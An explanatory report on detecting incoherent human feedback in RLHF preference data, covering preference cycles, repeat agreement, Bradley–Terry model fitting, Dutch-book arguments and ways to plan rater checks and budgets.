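# Showing Overseers the Implications of Their Judgments to Detect Incoherent Feedback

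## What it means to show overseers the implications of their judgments

Implication feedback is a way of improving people's judgments by showing them what follows from their answers and letting them change those answers if they do not accept the result. Decision analysts, who help people think through hard choices, have worked in roughly this way for decades. The method has a newer use with AI, because developers train AI systems on human judgments, which are often inconsistent with each other.

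Suppose a rater comparing a chatbot's answers to the same question prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each choice may be sensible on its own, perhaps because A is more accurate than B, B is clearer than C, and C is safer than A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains such patterns this way, with different attributes dominating different comparisons. Together, though, the three choices form a cycle, which breaks transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

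Now a developer uses the choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. The usual kind is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which every option has one score and the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that single scores force transitivity. To fit these choices, A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's, which is impossible.

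Training continues without a warning and produces scores that compromise among the three choices. If the choices appear equally often in the data, A, B and C get equal scores, as if the rater were indifferent, even though each preference was firm. If the data contain many comparisons of A with B and of B with C but few of C with A, A gets the highest score and the rater's choice of C over A is lost as if it were noise.

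*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports how poorly Bradley–Terry reward models did on four datasets of cyclic preferences. In one dataset, honest was preferred to truthful, truthful to helpful, and helpful to honest. The models got between 50.0 and 62.9 percent of the choices right, where guessing would get 50 percent. They could not have done much better, because any ranking of three options contradicts at least one choice in a cycle. A model that can represent cycles got every choice right. Using such a model is one remedy, but because nobody asked the rater about the cycle, it also preserves any choices the rater would have taken back on seeing it.

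### Whose judgments these are

An overseer is a person, or an AI model standing in for one, whose judgments developers use to train, select or check an AI system. Raters are the overseers who compare or score individual outputs, usually for pay. A specialist who estimates how likely a new system is to leak private data is an overseer but not a rater.

Raters produce preference data, which record judgments that one output is better than another. In the process Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a person compares two answers to the same prompt and marks a preference on a scale, such as a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale that does not allow ties. Developers commonly reduce this rating to which answer was preferred before they train the reward model, and then adjust the AI system so that its answers earn higher scores from it. Outside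 vendors do much of the labeling, and a smaller contract can cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks. Some data come from ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button. Teams that cannot afford human data often use another AI model's judgments instead, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments went into the latest models.

Lambert also notes that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. A rater can therefore judge hundreds of pairs carefully and separately without ever seeing how one choice bears on another.

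An implication here is something that a person did not state but that follows from their judgments, either alone or together with a stated model. For example, if a rater prefers A to B and B to C, it follows by transitivity that they prefer A to C. A computer can also use the Bradley–Terry model to produce a full ranking from two hundred choices. That ranking depends on an assumption the rater never made, so a rater who objects to it may disagree only with the model and not with their own choices. Implication feedback is given to people, whereas the "human feedback" in the name of the training method means the judgments that people give to an AI system.

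### Incoherence, low repeat agreement and misfit

Judgments are coherent if they can all hold at once under a stated rule, such as transitivity or the laws of probability. People easily confuse incoherence with two other problems, and each needs a different fix.

- Incoherence: a rater picks A over B, B over C and C over A.
- Low repeat agreement: a rater picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday.
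- Misfit: raters mostly pick A over B, A over C and B over C, with no cycle anywhere, and the fitted scores still put B on top.

Repeat agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) lists it with transitivity among six axioms of coherent choice, but there is good reason to treat the two separately, because both random and consistent answers can produce a cycle. If a rater tosses a coin for each of the three pairs among three options, eight patterns of choice are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so the rater produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence of circular preferences. But a rater who always weighs accuracy in one pair and safety in another can repeat the same cycle every time they are asked.

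Asking the same question again is an imperfect way to tell the two apart, because people remember their earlier answers. High agreement between the answers may therefore partly reflect memory. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) points out that when people are asked for a probability again, those who recall their earlier answer do not supply an independent second measurement.

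Misfit is a gap between judgments and the model fitted to them, and it can occur even when the judgments are coherent. Xing (2026) constructs an example in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* in which raters choose A over B in roughly 60 of 100 comparisons, A over C in 60 of 100, and B over C in 88 of 100. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But when all pairs are equally common, the fitted model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B, with 128 wins, above A, with 120. Xing attributes this to attention, because B's advantage over C is easy to see while A's advantages take effort to notice. Telling these raters to be more consistent would not help, since their judgments contain no contradiction.

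Pooling votes makes it even harder to tell whether any one person's judgments are incoherent. Xing also analyzed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. Single scores for each model cannot represent 4.2 percent of the voting pattern, compared with an average of 2.5 percent from sampling noise alone. So the votes contain some real circularity, though not much, and it need not come from any individual voter. If one person ranks the models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though none of the three has contradicted themselves. Implication feedback therefore needs to keep each person's judgments separate.

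### Why incoherence matters

The classic argument uses bets. An overseer assigns a probability of 0.10 to an answer being harmful and 0.85 to it not being harmful, and treats both numbers as fair prices. A buyer pays the overseer 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the answer is harmful, and 85 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is not. Exactly one ticket must win, so the overseer collects 95 cents, pays out $1, and loses five cents whether or not the answer is harmful.

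Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey and credits Bruno de Finetti with the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that are not open to a Dutch book. The argument rests on a theorem that, for any betting prices that break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. The argument has limits, according to the same source. The overseer can refuse to bet, and would make a sure gain if a buyer were foolish enough to take the other side of both bets.

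Nobody bets against raters, but the inconsistency still matters for AI because a developer's decision about the same answer can depend on which question the overseer was asked. Suppose the developer blocks any answer whose chance of harm is above 0.12. With the first number, the chance of harm is 0.10, so the answer passes. With the second number, it is 1 minus 0.85, or 0.15, so the developer blocks the answer.

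The argument does not show which of the two numbers is wrong. The overseer can remove the Dutch book by raising 0.10 to 0.15, raising 0.85 to 0.90, or changing both so that they sum to 1. Lindley and colleagues give a real example, in which one of them estimated the probabilities of what another would die of: heart failure 0.33, cancer 0.27, any other disease 0.23, and anything other than natural causes 0.12. These total 0.95 instead of 1, so at least one number has to change, but the laws of probability don't determine which. One of their methods for correcting such numbers makes the substantial assumption that the person has an underlying set of coherent probabilities, which the questioning distorts.

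A coherent judgment can still be wrong. An overseer who gives a harmless pancake recipe a 0.90 probability of being harmful and a 0.10 probability of not being harmful is coherent, because the two probabilities add up to 1. Lindley and colleagues distinguish coherence from accuracy, which compares an estimate with a known value, and from calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives rain a probability of 2/3, it rains on about two thirds of those days.

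Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, consider a person whose choices among three options form a cycle. At least one choice has to change if the person is to have transitive preferences, but here too, the cycle alone doesn't show which one. To know that, an observer would have to find the particular error in reasoning behind the choice, which the person who made it is at least in a position to look for.

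### Savage changes his mind

The best-known case of someone examining the implications of their own judgments took place over lunch in Paris in May 1952. Leonard Savage had come to a symposium to present his axioms of rational choice. Maurice Allais, a critic of the theory, asked him to choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then between Gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, the arrangement Savage later used to think them through.

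| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. The table makes the inconsistency easier to see than Allais's original description, which gave only probabilities. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so by Savage's axiom they should not affect the choice. Without that column, Gamble 3 is identical to Gamble 1 and Gamble 4 is identical to Gamble 2, so anyone who prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 should also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

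Savage reversed his second choice and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that the original pair of choices still attracted him. Dietrich and colleagues argue that he reversed it because he looked at the gambles in a new arrangement and found that he preferred something else, not because he told himself that rationality required it. If they are right, that is encouraging for anyone who hopes to help raters by changing how choices are displayed. He could have satisfied the axiom equally well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage also held that a person who has tentatively accepted a theory must decide, case by case, whether to keep the first impression or "to accept the implications of the theory for it".

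Savage's example is limited evidence because he was one person choosing between hypothetical fortunes, and his own axiom was at stake. Allais still thought the original choices were reasonable. Experiments with ordinary participants and real payments, including Nielsen and Rehbeck's, came much later.

Decision analysts, meanwhile, made such checks routine. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes an analyst who fits a formula to a client's preferences, verifies its assumptions with the client, and checks the numbers for internal consistency. In one study Keeney summarizes, twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers fitted a formula to each pilot's answers, had the pilot choose one landing from each of forty further pairs, and compared those choices with the ones the formula implied.

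A parallel practice developed for probabilities. Elicitation is a procedure for getting probabilities, values or preferences from people, structured to limit the bias that careless questions introduce. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) recounts that analysts began to take personal probabilities seriously as a basis for decisions in the 1960s and 1970s, at about the time psychologists were discovering this bias.

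### The procedure

Implication feedback has six steps. Most of the evidence about them comes from probability elicitation, laboratory choices between gambles, and studies of how people value states of health. The few direct tests on preference data for AI are recent.

1. Ask. The questions have to leave room for contradiction. A rater who compares A with B and B with C, and never C with A, cannot produce a cycle, and the data will look cleaner than the rater's preferences are.
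2. Compute what the answers imply: a ranking, a fitted probability distribution, a set of inferred priorities, or simply a rule that the answers break.
3. Show the result in a form the person can judge. Savage needed a table of tickets. *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts a preference model's inferences into ordinary language that people can edit, with a language model proposing reasons as short as "Preference for satirical, irreverent humor".
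4. Let the person revise. They may change any of the answers, reject the rule or the model, or leave everything as it stands. If the screen suggests which answer to change, the revision may record the suggestion and not the person's view.
5. Test whether the revised judgments are better by some standard other than coherence. A rater can always remove a cycle by flipping whichever choice is quickest to flip, so the disappearance of the cycle proves very little. Better tests are whether the new answers come closer to known facts, hold up when someone asks again a week later, or predict fresh choices.
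6. Handle what remains. Some people will look at their own cycle, understand it and keep it. The developer then has to choose between dropping those judgments, averaging over them, training a model that can represent them, and going back to find out what the rater was weighing in each pair.

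## Choosing questions whose answers can contradict each other

If a rater judges 500 pairs of chatbot answers, each pair responding to a different prompt, and sees each pair only once, the judgments can't contradict each other, even if the rater chose by tossing a coin. Contradictions can appear only when two or more questions concern the same thing, so a developer who wants to detect them has to plan such questions before labeling starts.

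Few developers choose questions whose answers can contradict each other. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may not reflect genuine preferences. To test this, they needed datasets in which the same person had judged similar items more than once. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms because in more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates an output again.

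Saving money makes the problem worse. Comparing every pair among 12 documents takes 66 judgments, and the number grows with the square of the number of documents. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (Hui and Berberich, 2017) explains that researchers who assume transitivity can ask for far fewer judgments and infer the rest. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) sketches software that does this. Once a rater has preferred A to B and B to C, the software skips the comparison of A with C and records A as the winner, so the data are perfectly transitive however careless the rater was.

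### Asking the same question twice

The simplest check is to ask the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed 87 people pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored facts about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0 percent), even though the researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially.

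To estimate a rater's error rate from repeated questions, suppose each judgment is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. A judgment is wrong here if it departs from the rater's own settled ranking, so a rater with odd tastes may make no errors. The two answers to a repeated question differ when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2e(1−e). If 32 percent of repeated questions get different answers, e(1−e) is 0.16 and e is 0.2, or one wrong judgment in five.

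This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 75 repeats. Sampling error alone is compatible with agreement from about 57 to 79 percent, which puts e between 0.12 and 0.31, and the real uncertainty is larger because the answers came from just ten people. Still, an error rate near 0.2 would matter to anyone grading a reward model on such data, because a model that perfectly reproduced every rater's settled ranking would match only about 80 percent of the recorded choices.

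Repeating a question fails to detect stable cycles and some kinds of carelessness. For example, a rater who always picks the answer on the left will agree with themselves every time unless the repeat swaps the sides.

### Completing a triple

Suppose a rater's settled ranking is A, then B, then C, and the rater compares all three pairs. The table shows what happens when exactly one answer contradicts that ranking.

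| Wrong comparison | Recorded choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | B over A, B over C, A over C | Ranking B, A, C |
| B with C | A over B, C over B, A over C | Ranking A, C, B |
| A with C | A over B, B over C, C over A | Cycle |

A single mistake produces a cycle only if it is about the best and worst options, A and C. A single mistake about either of the other pairs produces a consistent but wrong ranking. A cycle also appears if the rater gets both of those pairs wrong but compares A and C correctly. The total probability of a cycle is e(1−e)² + e²(1−e), which simplifies to e(1−e), half the rate at which repeats disagree.

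With an error rate e of 0.2, 16 percent of triples are cycles, although 49 percent contain at least one error. Pure guessing, with e at 0.5, produces cycles in only 25 percent of triples. Transitivity rates therefore make raters look more accurate than they are. If 90 percent of a rater's triples are transitive, e is about 0.11, or one wrong judgment in nine.

A developer can make this check more efficient by choosing which triples to complete. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which describes a large set of preferences between long answers, points out that three answers to a question are not always enough to test for a cycle. If B beats both A and C, no choice between A and C can create one. It is therefore better to wait for the first two replies and ask the third question only when they form a chain, such as A over B and B over C.

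Suppose e is 0.2 and the option shared by the first two pairs is equally likely to be the best, middle or worst of the three. If it is the middle one, the two replies form a chain with probability 0.68. Otherwise they form a chain only if exactly one is wrong, which has probability 0.32. So 44 percent of triples reach the third question. These include all the cycles, which make up 16 percent of triples, so the third reply completes a cycle 36 percent of the time, slightly more often than the 32 percent at which repeating a question exposes a contradiction. Pure guessing would complete a cycle 50 percent of the time, so cycle rates from this design should not be compared with the usual guessing rate of 25 percent.

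Hui and Berberich measured the transitivity of relevance judgments by paying workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower to say which of two documents was more relevant to a search query. They used 12 queries with 12 documents each, and pooled the votes of at least three workers for each pair. They found that 96 percent of triples were transitive when workers had to pick a winner, but only 75 percent were when workers could declare a tie.

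Most of the drop came from triples with two or more ties, of which only 32 percent were transitive, compared with 98 percent of triples without ties. People may see no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and still notice one between A and C. Amidei offers another explanation, that random answers are transitive 75 percent of the time without ties but only 48 percent with them. This cannot explain the whole drop, because strict choices covered 84 percent of the distance from guessing to perfect transitivity, while choices with ties covered 52 percent.

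The 96 percent comes from pooled votes, which cancel many individual errors, and different workers usually judged the three pairs in a triple. It therefore does not measure how coherent each worker was. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study in which six trained judges each compared all the pairs, and 99 percent of triples were transitive. Judging relevance to a search query is also a narrower task than judging which chatbot answer is better.

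Amidei prefers triples to repeats because triples need no second session, but warns that someone judging overall quality may switch criteria between pairs, so triples suit a fixed criterion such as grammaticality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly proposes that cycles in AI models' choices may come from mixing several orderings that are each consistent. Such switching is a nuisance to a researcher who only wants to know how careful a rater is. But it is a good reason to use triples for implication feedback, because a rater can discover the switch from a cycle but never from a repeat.

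### When some comparisons are harder than others

The formulas assume that every comparison is equally error-prone. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, the lower-scored option is less likely to be chosen as the gap between the two scores grows, and the memory-use data show a similar pattern. People stuck with 73.9 percent of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6 percent of those they had marked "slightly better", which correspond to error rates of about 0.15 and 0.29.

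A single error in a triple creates a cycle only if it is in the comparison between the best and worst options. That error is also the least likely, because those two options are usually the furthest apart. If the error rate e is 0.29 for the two close comparisons and 0.15 for the distant one, 15 percent of triples are cycles, whereas using the average error rate for all three comparisons would give 18 percent. A developer who estimates the error rate from the share of cycles would therefore overestimate the raters' accuracy.

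Repeats have the same weakness. A rater who is certain about half the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest is wrong a quarter of the time. That rater also changes their answer on a quarter of the repeats, so the formula gives an e of only 0.15. The estimate falls further if the rater remembers earlier answers or misreads the same technical term both times.

Allowing ties raises the measured disagreement rate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included "about the same" in its scale and counted a change from a preference to a tie as a disagreement, even though the person had not reversed their choice.

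### Pairs with an obvious answer

In some pairs, one option is better in every respect, such as a correct answer next to a copy with a mistake added. Choosing the worse option breaks a rule, and a single question is enough to detect it. Hui and Berberich put one test question with a known answer among every eight pairs and excluded workers whose accuracy fell below 70 percent.

Obvious pairs are the best way to spot guessing. A guesser has about a 1 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten right, compared with 91 percent for a careful rater who slips on one in twenty. Repeats distinguish guessers from other raters much less sharply. In 20 repeats, a rater with an e of 0.2 would disagree with themselves about 6 times and a guesser about 10 times, and chance can easily erase that difference.

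But passing a check with an obvious answer reveals little about how a rater handles close calls, where most errors happen. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. The developer also decides what counts as obvious. In PluriHarms, where 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, the researchers chose four pairs in which one prompt seemed clearly worse. For instance, they expected a request for pupils' personal details to score higher than a question about how a school records grades. In 7.9 percent of cases, raters scored the prompt that was expected to be less harmful more than 15 points higher than the other. Some of these raters may simply have disagreed with the researchers.

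### Scoring and choosing

A rater who gives one answer a 6 and another a 4 implies a preference for the first, and a direct choice between the two can contradict it. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgment on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk either scored single answers from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two, with ties allowed. The scores and the choices agreed on only 40.6 percent of pairs.

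Most disagreements were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a preference. The two methods produced opposite winners in 14.2 percent of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

Even the reversals may not show anyone contradicting themselves, because 13 workers did the scoring and a different 13 did the choosing. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement between one worker's choices and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie, and found it was 62.7 percent. Agreement between scores and choices, calculated the same way, is 63 percent. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for much of the mismatch between scores and choices, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first involves a single worker and the second only pooled judgments.

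The evaluation format did affect which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues selected answers using two reward models, one trained on choices and the other on scores. When people compared answers directly, the model trained on choices raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 points, and the model trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the model trained on scores did better, raising the win rate by 5.0 points compared with 4.3.

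The same person has to both choose between the options and put a number on each, or the incoherence won't show. Psychologists have done this with gambles. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 work on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble and then put a higher number on the other.

Using one person also avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator's average on a 1-to-5 scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10 to 81 percent across annotators, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. This check still misses any mistake that a rater makes in both formats, and it requires three judgments for each pair.

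### Equivalent wordings

The same request in different words should get the same judgment. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points, and in another 12.5 percent by 16 to 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of the same request.

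Averages can hide contradictions between an individual rater's answers. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app had almost identical mean scores (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22.2 percent of raters gave them scores more than 30 points apart. Some scored the second version higher and others scored it lower, so the differences mostly cancelled out. For the reactor prompts, the change in wording shifted scores in one direction, so the means differed too (79.6 and 64.7).

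A rater who misunderstands the task in the same way each time passes this consistency check. Two raters can each be consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other takes it to mean "comforting". Deciding whether questions are equivalent also requires judgment, and in this case a single researcher made that decision.

### How inconsistent the raters in PRISM and PluriHarms were

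Ghafouri and colleagues propose four diagnostics to test whether a rater's answers stay consistent over time, across equivalent wordings, across different presentation orders, and across different items that involve the same value. They applied the first to PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and the second to PluriHarms.

They began by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent. The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of their pairs in PRISM and 36.7 percent in PluriHarms.

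These rates are less reliable than they look. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (54.9 percent) were inconsistent, so the PRISM rate might be a fifth or more than half. Similar prompts can also get different replies, which deserve different scores, and only 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs matched exactly in prompt, reply and AI model. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differ in ways that should change the score. The other three pairs are equivalent, which makes them better evidence, and their scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2 percent of cases.

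Among the 44 exact matches, one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers read each case and judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference to report. They attributed 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to apparent confusion about the task, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. These are interpretations, and differences earlier in the conversation could explain some of the gaps in scores. Because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases, the 44 do not show how often raters score an exact repeat inconsistently.

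In the paper's most striking result, leaving out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. An appendix instead simulates panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The more consistent half also scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

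However, the researchers measured inconsistency by grouping prompts by theme and comparing the spread of each rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who carefully separates them will have a wide spread, while one who gives them all 95 will have almost none. The result shows that the choice of raters can change the labels, but not that the excluded raters contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

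They also found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who had a high ratio. If that holds for contradictions, developers cannot avoid the problem by recruiting a certain kind of person, so they need to run some checks on every rater.

### Shifts that many raters share

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how raters who spend long hours on distressing material may start to favor answers that offer immediate comfort. Colleagues working under the same conditions may shift with them, and even careful checks could miss the problem. If 20 percent of judgments come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer, the pooled preference moves by 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions will not remove the shift.

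Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. In one illustration, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

So far this is a hypothesis with invented numbers. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and the planned pilot study would examine AI models' outputs and collect no data from raters. But the idea bears on when to repeat a question. If the rater is in the same state both times, the answers may agree and the shift will stay hidden. A developer could ask once early in one session and again late in another, and record the time and how much distressing material the rater had recently seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model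 version and changes in the instructions.

### How much of the budget to spend

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding 5 to 10 percent to the ordinary labeling cost for routine work, which pays for repeats alone, 15 to 25 percent for important datasets, which adds equivalent wordings, and 50 percent or more for research-grade validation. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, each separated from the original by 20 or more other items and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5 percent of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 bill.

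A rater who will make 500 judgments can reasonably use 100 of them for checks. The table shows one way to divide these 100 and roughly how many contradictions to expect if the equal-error assumption holds.

| Use | Judgments | Contradictions if e = 0.1 | If e = 0.2 | If guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats, half with sides swapped | 40 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Third pairs that complete a chain | 40 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
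| Pairs with an obvious answer | 10 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 5 |
| Reworded questions | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Supplying 40 chains requires about 200 of the 400 new judgments to come in twos that share an item, such as A with B and B with C. The third comparison in each chain, A with C, is also new, so the developer can use it for training. That leaves an overhead of 60 judgments, or 12 percent. Asking overseers to score items as well as choose between them is worthwhile only if the developer plans to mix the two formats.

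With 40 repeats, a developer can estimate one rater's reliability to within about 14 percentage points. Ten raters with 40 repeats each narrow the margin for the group to about 5 points. The developer cannot assess raters individually if they make only a few dozen judgments, so it has to pool their repeats.

A plan like this estimates how often raters err but doesn't find most of their errors. With e at 0.2, about 80 of the 400 new judgments are wrong, and the checks expose only around 30 contradictions. A developer who also wants raters to revise their choices should collect comparisons of every pair of answers to a prompt. Four answers make six pairs and four triples, and every pair belongs to two of the triples. Sixty-six such prompts would use 396 judgments and produce 264 triples, about 42 of them cycles. The drawback is less variety, because the same judgments spread over linked and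 single pairs would cover about 300 prompts.

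## Computing the ranking that a set of choices implies

When a rater compares every pair among four answers to one prompt, the developer gets six choices. The developer wants to turn these into a ranking the rater can inspect, and to identify any choice that doesn't fit the ranking.

### Counting cycles

Suppose the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. The triple A, B, C forms a cycle, and the other three triples, which all include D, are transitive.

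A program can count the transitive triples from win totals alone. In a transitive triple, one answer beats both of the others, and in a cycle none does. An answer with w wins beats both answers in w(w−1)/2 pairs, so summing this over all answers gives the number of transitive triples. A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, which makes 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 transitive triples out of 4.

In 1940 the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith used the cycle count to define a consistency coefficient, which is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) gives that maximum for n options as (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even and (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd. For four answers the maximum is 2, so this rater, with one cycle, has a coefficient of 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

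That coefficient is no better than chance. Guessing turns one triple in four into a cycle on average, which also gives an average coefficient of 0.5. With three answers the average for guessing is 0.75, and with ten it is 0.25, so a developer should compare a coefficient with the chance level for the same number of answers.

R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces an example from the 1940 paper, in which a dog chose between six foods in pairs. The dog preferred meat to every other food except apple, and meat was the only food it passed over for apple. Its choices contain five of a possible eight cycles, which gives a coefficient of 0.375. Random choices among six foods also produce five cycles on average, although a comment in the documentation calls this result "moderate consistency". Four of the five cycles include the choice of apple over meat, and the coefficient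 would have been 0.875 if the dog had picked meat instead. The number of cycles alone doesn't show whether they came from one odd choice or from general confusion.

The formula doesn't hold when ties are allowed. Kułakowski gives an example with four options in which one option beats a second, a third beats the fourth, and the other four comparisons are ties. All four triples are then inconsistent, which is twice the maximum the formula assumes, and the coefficient would be −1. A developer who allows ties needs the larger maximum that Kułakowski derives for that case.

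Counting cycles also ignores how strong each preference is. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) simulated ten comparisons for each pair of 30 items, with two overlapping cycles planted among the items. Counting cycles detected a problem in 7.8 percent of the simulations, while a test based on the gaps between the data and a fitted set of scores detected one in 81.8 percent. The simulated judgments recorded how much better one item was, so the test's advantage may be smaller for choices that record only which item is better.

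### Fitting scores to repeated choices

Fitted scores are more useful when the same overseer has judged each pair several times. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, use the Bradley–Terry model to describe a single person's errors. Each option has a fixed score. Whenever the person chooses, the model adds a new random error to each score, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Their choices can therefore vary while their preferences stay the same. Chen and Liu cite evidence that people repeat their choices between gambles about 75 to 85 percent of the time, as expected if they pick their preferred option 85 to 92 percent of the time.

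Suppose an overseer picks A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B over C in 8 of 10, and C over A in 6 of 10. People remember their earlier answers, so data like these are easier to get from an AI overseer, or from a person who sees equivalent versions of each pair.

*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) describes the standard way to fit the model, which Ernst Zermelo published in 1929. In this model, each answer has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another answer is its strength divided by the sum of both answers' strengths.

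1. Count the wins. A has 12 (8 against B and 4 against C), B has 10 and C has 8.
2. Set every strength to 1.
3. For each opponent, divide the number of comparisons by the sum of the two strengths, and add up the results. For A this is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10.
4. Divide the answer's wins by that total to get its new strength. A gets 12/10 = 1.2, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.8.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new strengths until they settle. The second round gives A 12/(10/2.2 + 10/2.0) = 1.26, B 0.99 and C 0.76.

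After a few more rounds, the strengths settle at a ratio of 1.31 to 1 to 0.76. The chance of A beating B is then 1.31/2.31, or 57 percent. The table compares the fitted chances with the actual choices.

| Pair | Times chosen in 10 | Fitted chance | Expected in 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 | 57% | 5.7 | +2.3 |
| B over C | 8 | 57% | 5.7 | +2.3 |
| A over C | 4 | 63% | 6.3 | −2.3 |

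The implied ranking is A, B, C. A ranks above C because it won more comparisons overall, even though the overseer chose C more often when comparing the two. An overseer who saw only the ranking could not tell that it conflicts with most of their choices between A and C, so the developer should show those choices alongside the ranking.

Newman also gives a variant of the calculation that reaches the same answer, sometimes more than a hundred times faster. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) also suggests that this variant is more efficient. Speed matters for a leaderboard with thousands of entries, but either method takes almost no time for one overseer and a few answers.

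In practice, the method also fails for perfectly coherent raters who judge each pair once. Their favorite answer wins every comparison, so its best-fitting strength is infinite, and the strength of their least favorite is zero. Newman explains that a finite fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other.

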